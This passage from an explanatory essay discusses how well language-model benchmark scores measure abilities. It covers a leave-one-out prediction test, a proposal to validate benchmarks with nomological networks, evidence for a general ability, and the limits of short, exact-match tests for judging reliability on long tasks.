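A more demanding test is whether the inferred abilities predict scores left out of the fit. Kearns left out one of the 19 subtasks at a time and estimated each language model's abilities from the other 18. He then fitted the relationship between those abilities and the lowest 80% of scores on the missing subtask, and used it to predict the highest 20%.

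| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error on the highest scores |
|---|---|
| Kearns's model | 1.156 |
| An earlier method that summarises the scores without modelling measurement error | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

Kearns's model did better than the earlier method on 12 of the 19 subtasks. The difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.637$), although the thesis's abstract presents it as an improvement, and about 70% of the difference came from a single subtask. The test covered only one collection of multiple-choice questions and used some scores from each missing subtask, so it doesn't show that the model can predict results on a separate benchmark.

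In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) proposes starting with a theory in the form of a nomological network, a set of predictions about how different abilities relate to one another. For example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores but be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. Researchers would write down these predictions, build tests for the narrow tasks that make up each ability, and check whether the scores of many models fit.

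If the scores did not fit the theory, either the tests or the theory could be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is less developed than psychological testing. He suggests starting with a theory of human abilities, since people will assume that "reasoning" means the same for a model as for a person. He accepts that abilities may be related differently in language models, in which case the theory would need to change.

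The paper is a conceptual proposal and does not test a network on any benchmark. Kearns's data suggest it would be easy to confirm a prediction that two scores will rise together, because all 19 subtasks were positively correlated with one another. Predictions that two abilities are unrelated would be a better test, especially after allowing for size.

### The case for a general ability

The positive correlations are also the best statistical evidence that language models have something like a general ability. Most psychologists accept a general factor as a useful description of why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Among the models Kearns studied, the average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and was still 0.48 after he controlled for size. Size accounted for less than half of the variation in the dominant ability. Even if size explained all of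 it, a model that improved on many tasks as it grew would still have become more broadly capable.

Scores on some tasks also help predict scores on others. In Kearns's experiment, both methods that used scores on the other subtasks had less than half the error of a prediction from size alone. ImageNet rankings carried over to other collections of images, and GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on text games as well as on ARC-AGI-3.

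People who treated low scores as a lasting limit have often been wrong, as the rapid rises on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 showed. Concluding that a task is impossible also requires assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a competition to predict teenagers' life outcomes, such as school grades. All 160 entries did poorly. The best scored 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. Before concluding that such outcomes are unpredictable, researchers would have to rule out a lack of data, missing information about the families and too little variety among the methods. Likewise, if today's language models fail a test, that is weak evidence about models trained differently.

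The correlations are a good reason not to dismiss benchmark progress as a series of unrelated tricks, but they may overstate how broad the ability is. All of Kearns's tests used multiple-choice questions, and many openly available language models are adapted from the same few originals, so they share strengths and weaknesses. Developers also have a strong incentive to improve on well-known benchmarks, so scores on them may rise faster than performance elsewhere.

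Reliability is harder to establish than a high average. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time, researchers would need 299 independent trials without a failure, or 2,995 for 99.9%. An average score also gives every failure the same weight, although deleting a customer database does far more harm than getting a puzzle wrong.

Long tasks may require abilities that short tests barely measure. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% scored at least some answers by checking for an exact match. Exact matching suits questions with a known answer, but not a month-long project that requires deciding what to do next and noticing mistakes that nobody points out. ARC-AGI-3 involves longer sequences of decisions, but the game still signals when a level is complete. Correlations between short tests can't show how well a model would manage a long project.

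The same problem applies to areas of work that nobody has tested. Kearns could predict the highest scores on a missing subtask partly because he had the lower scores on it, and there may be no comparable scores for managing a warehouse or investigating a fraud. Researchers could draw a random sample of real tasks from such work, decide in advance how to score them, and then check whether benchmark scores predict which models do well and how often those models fail.
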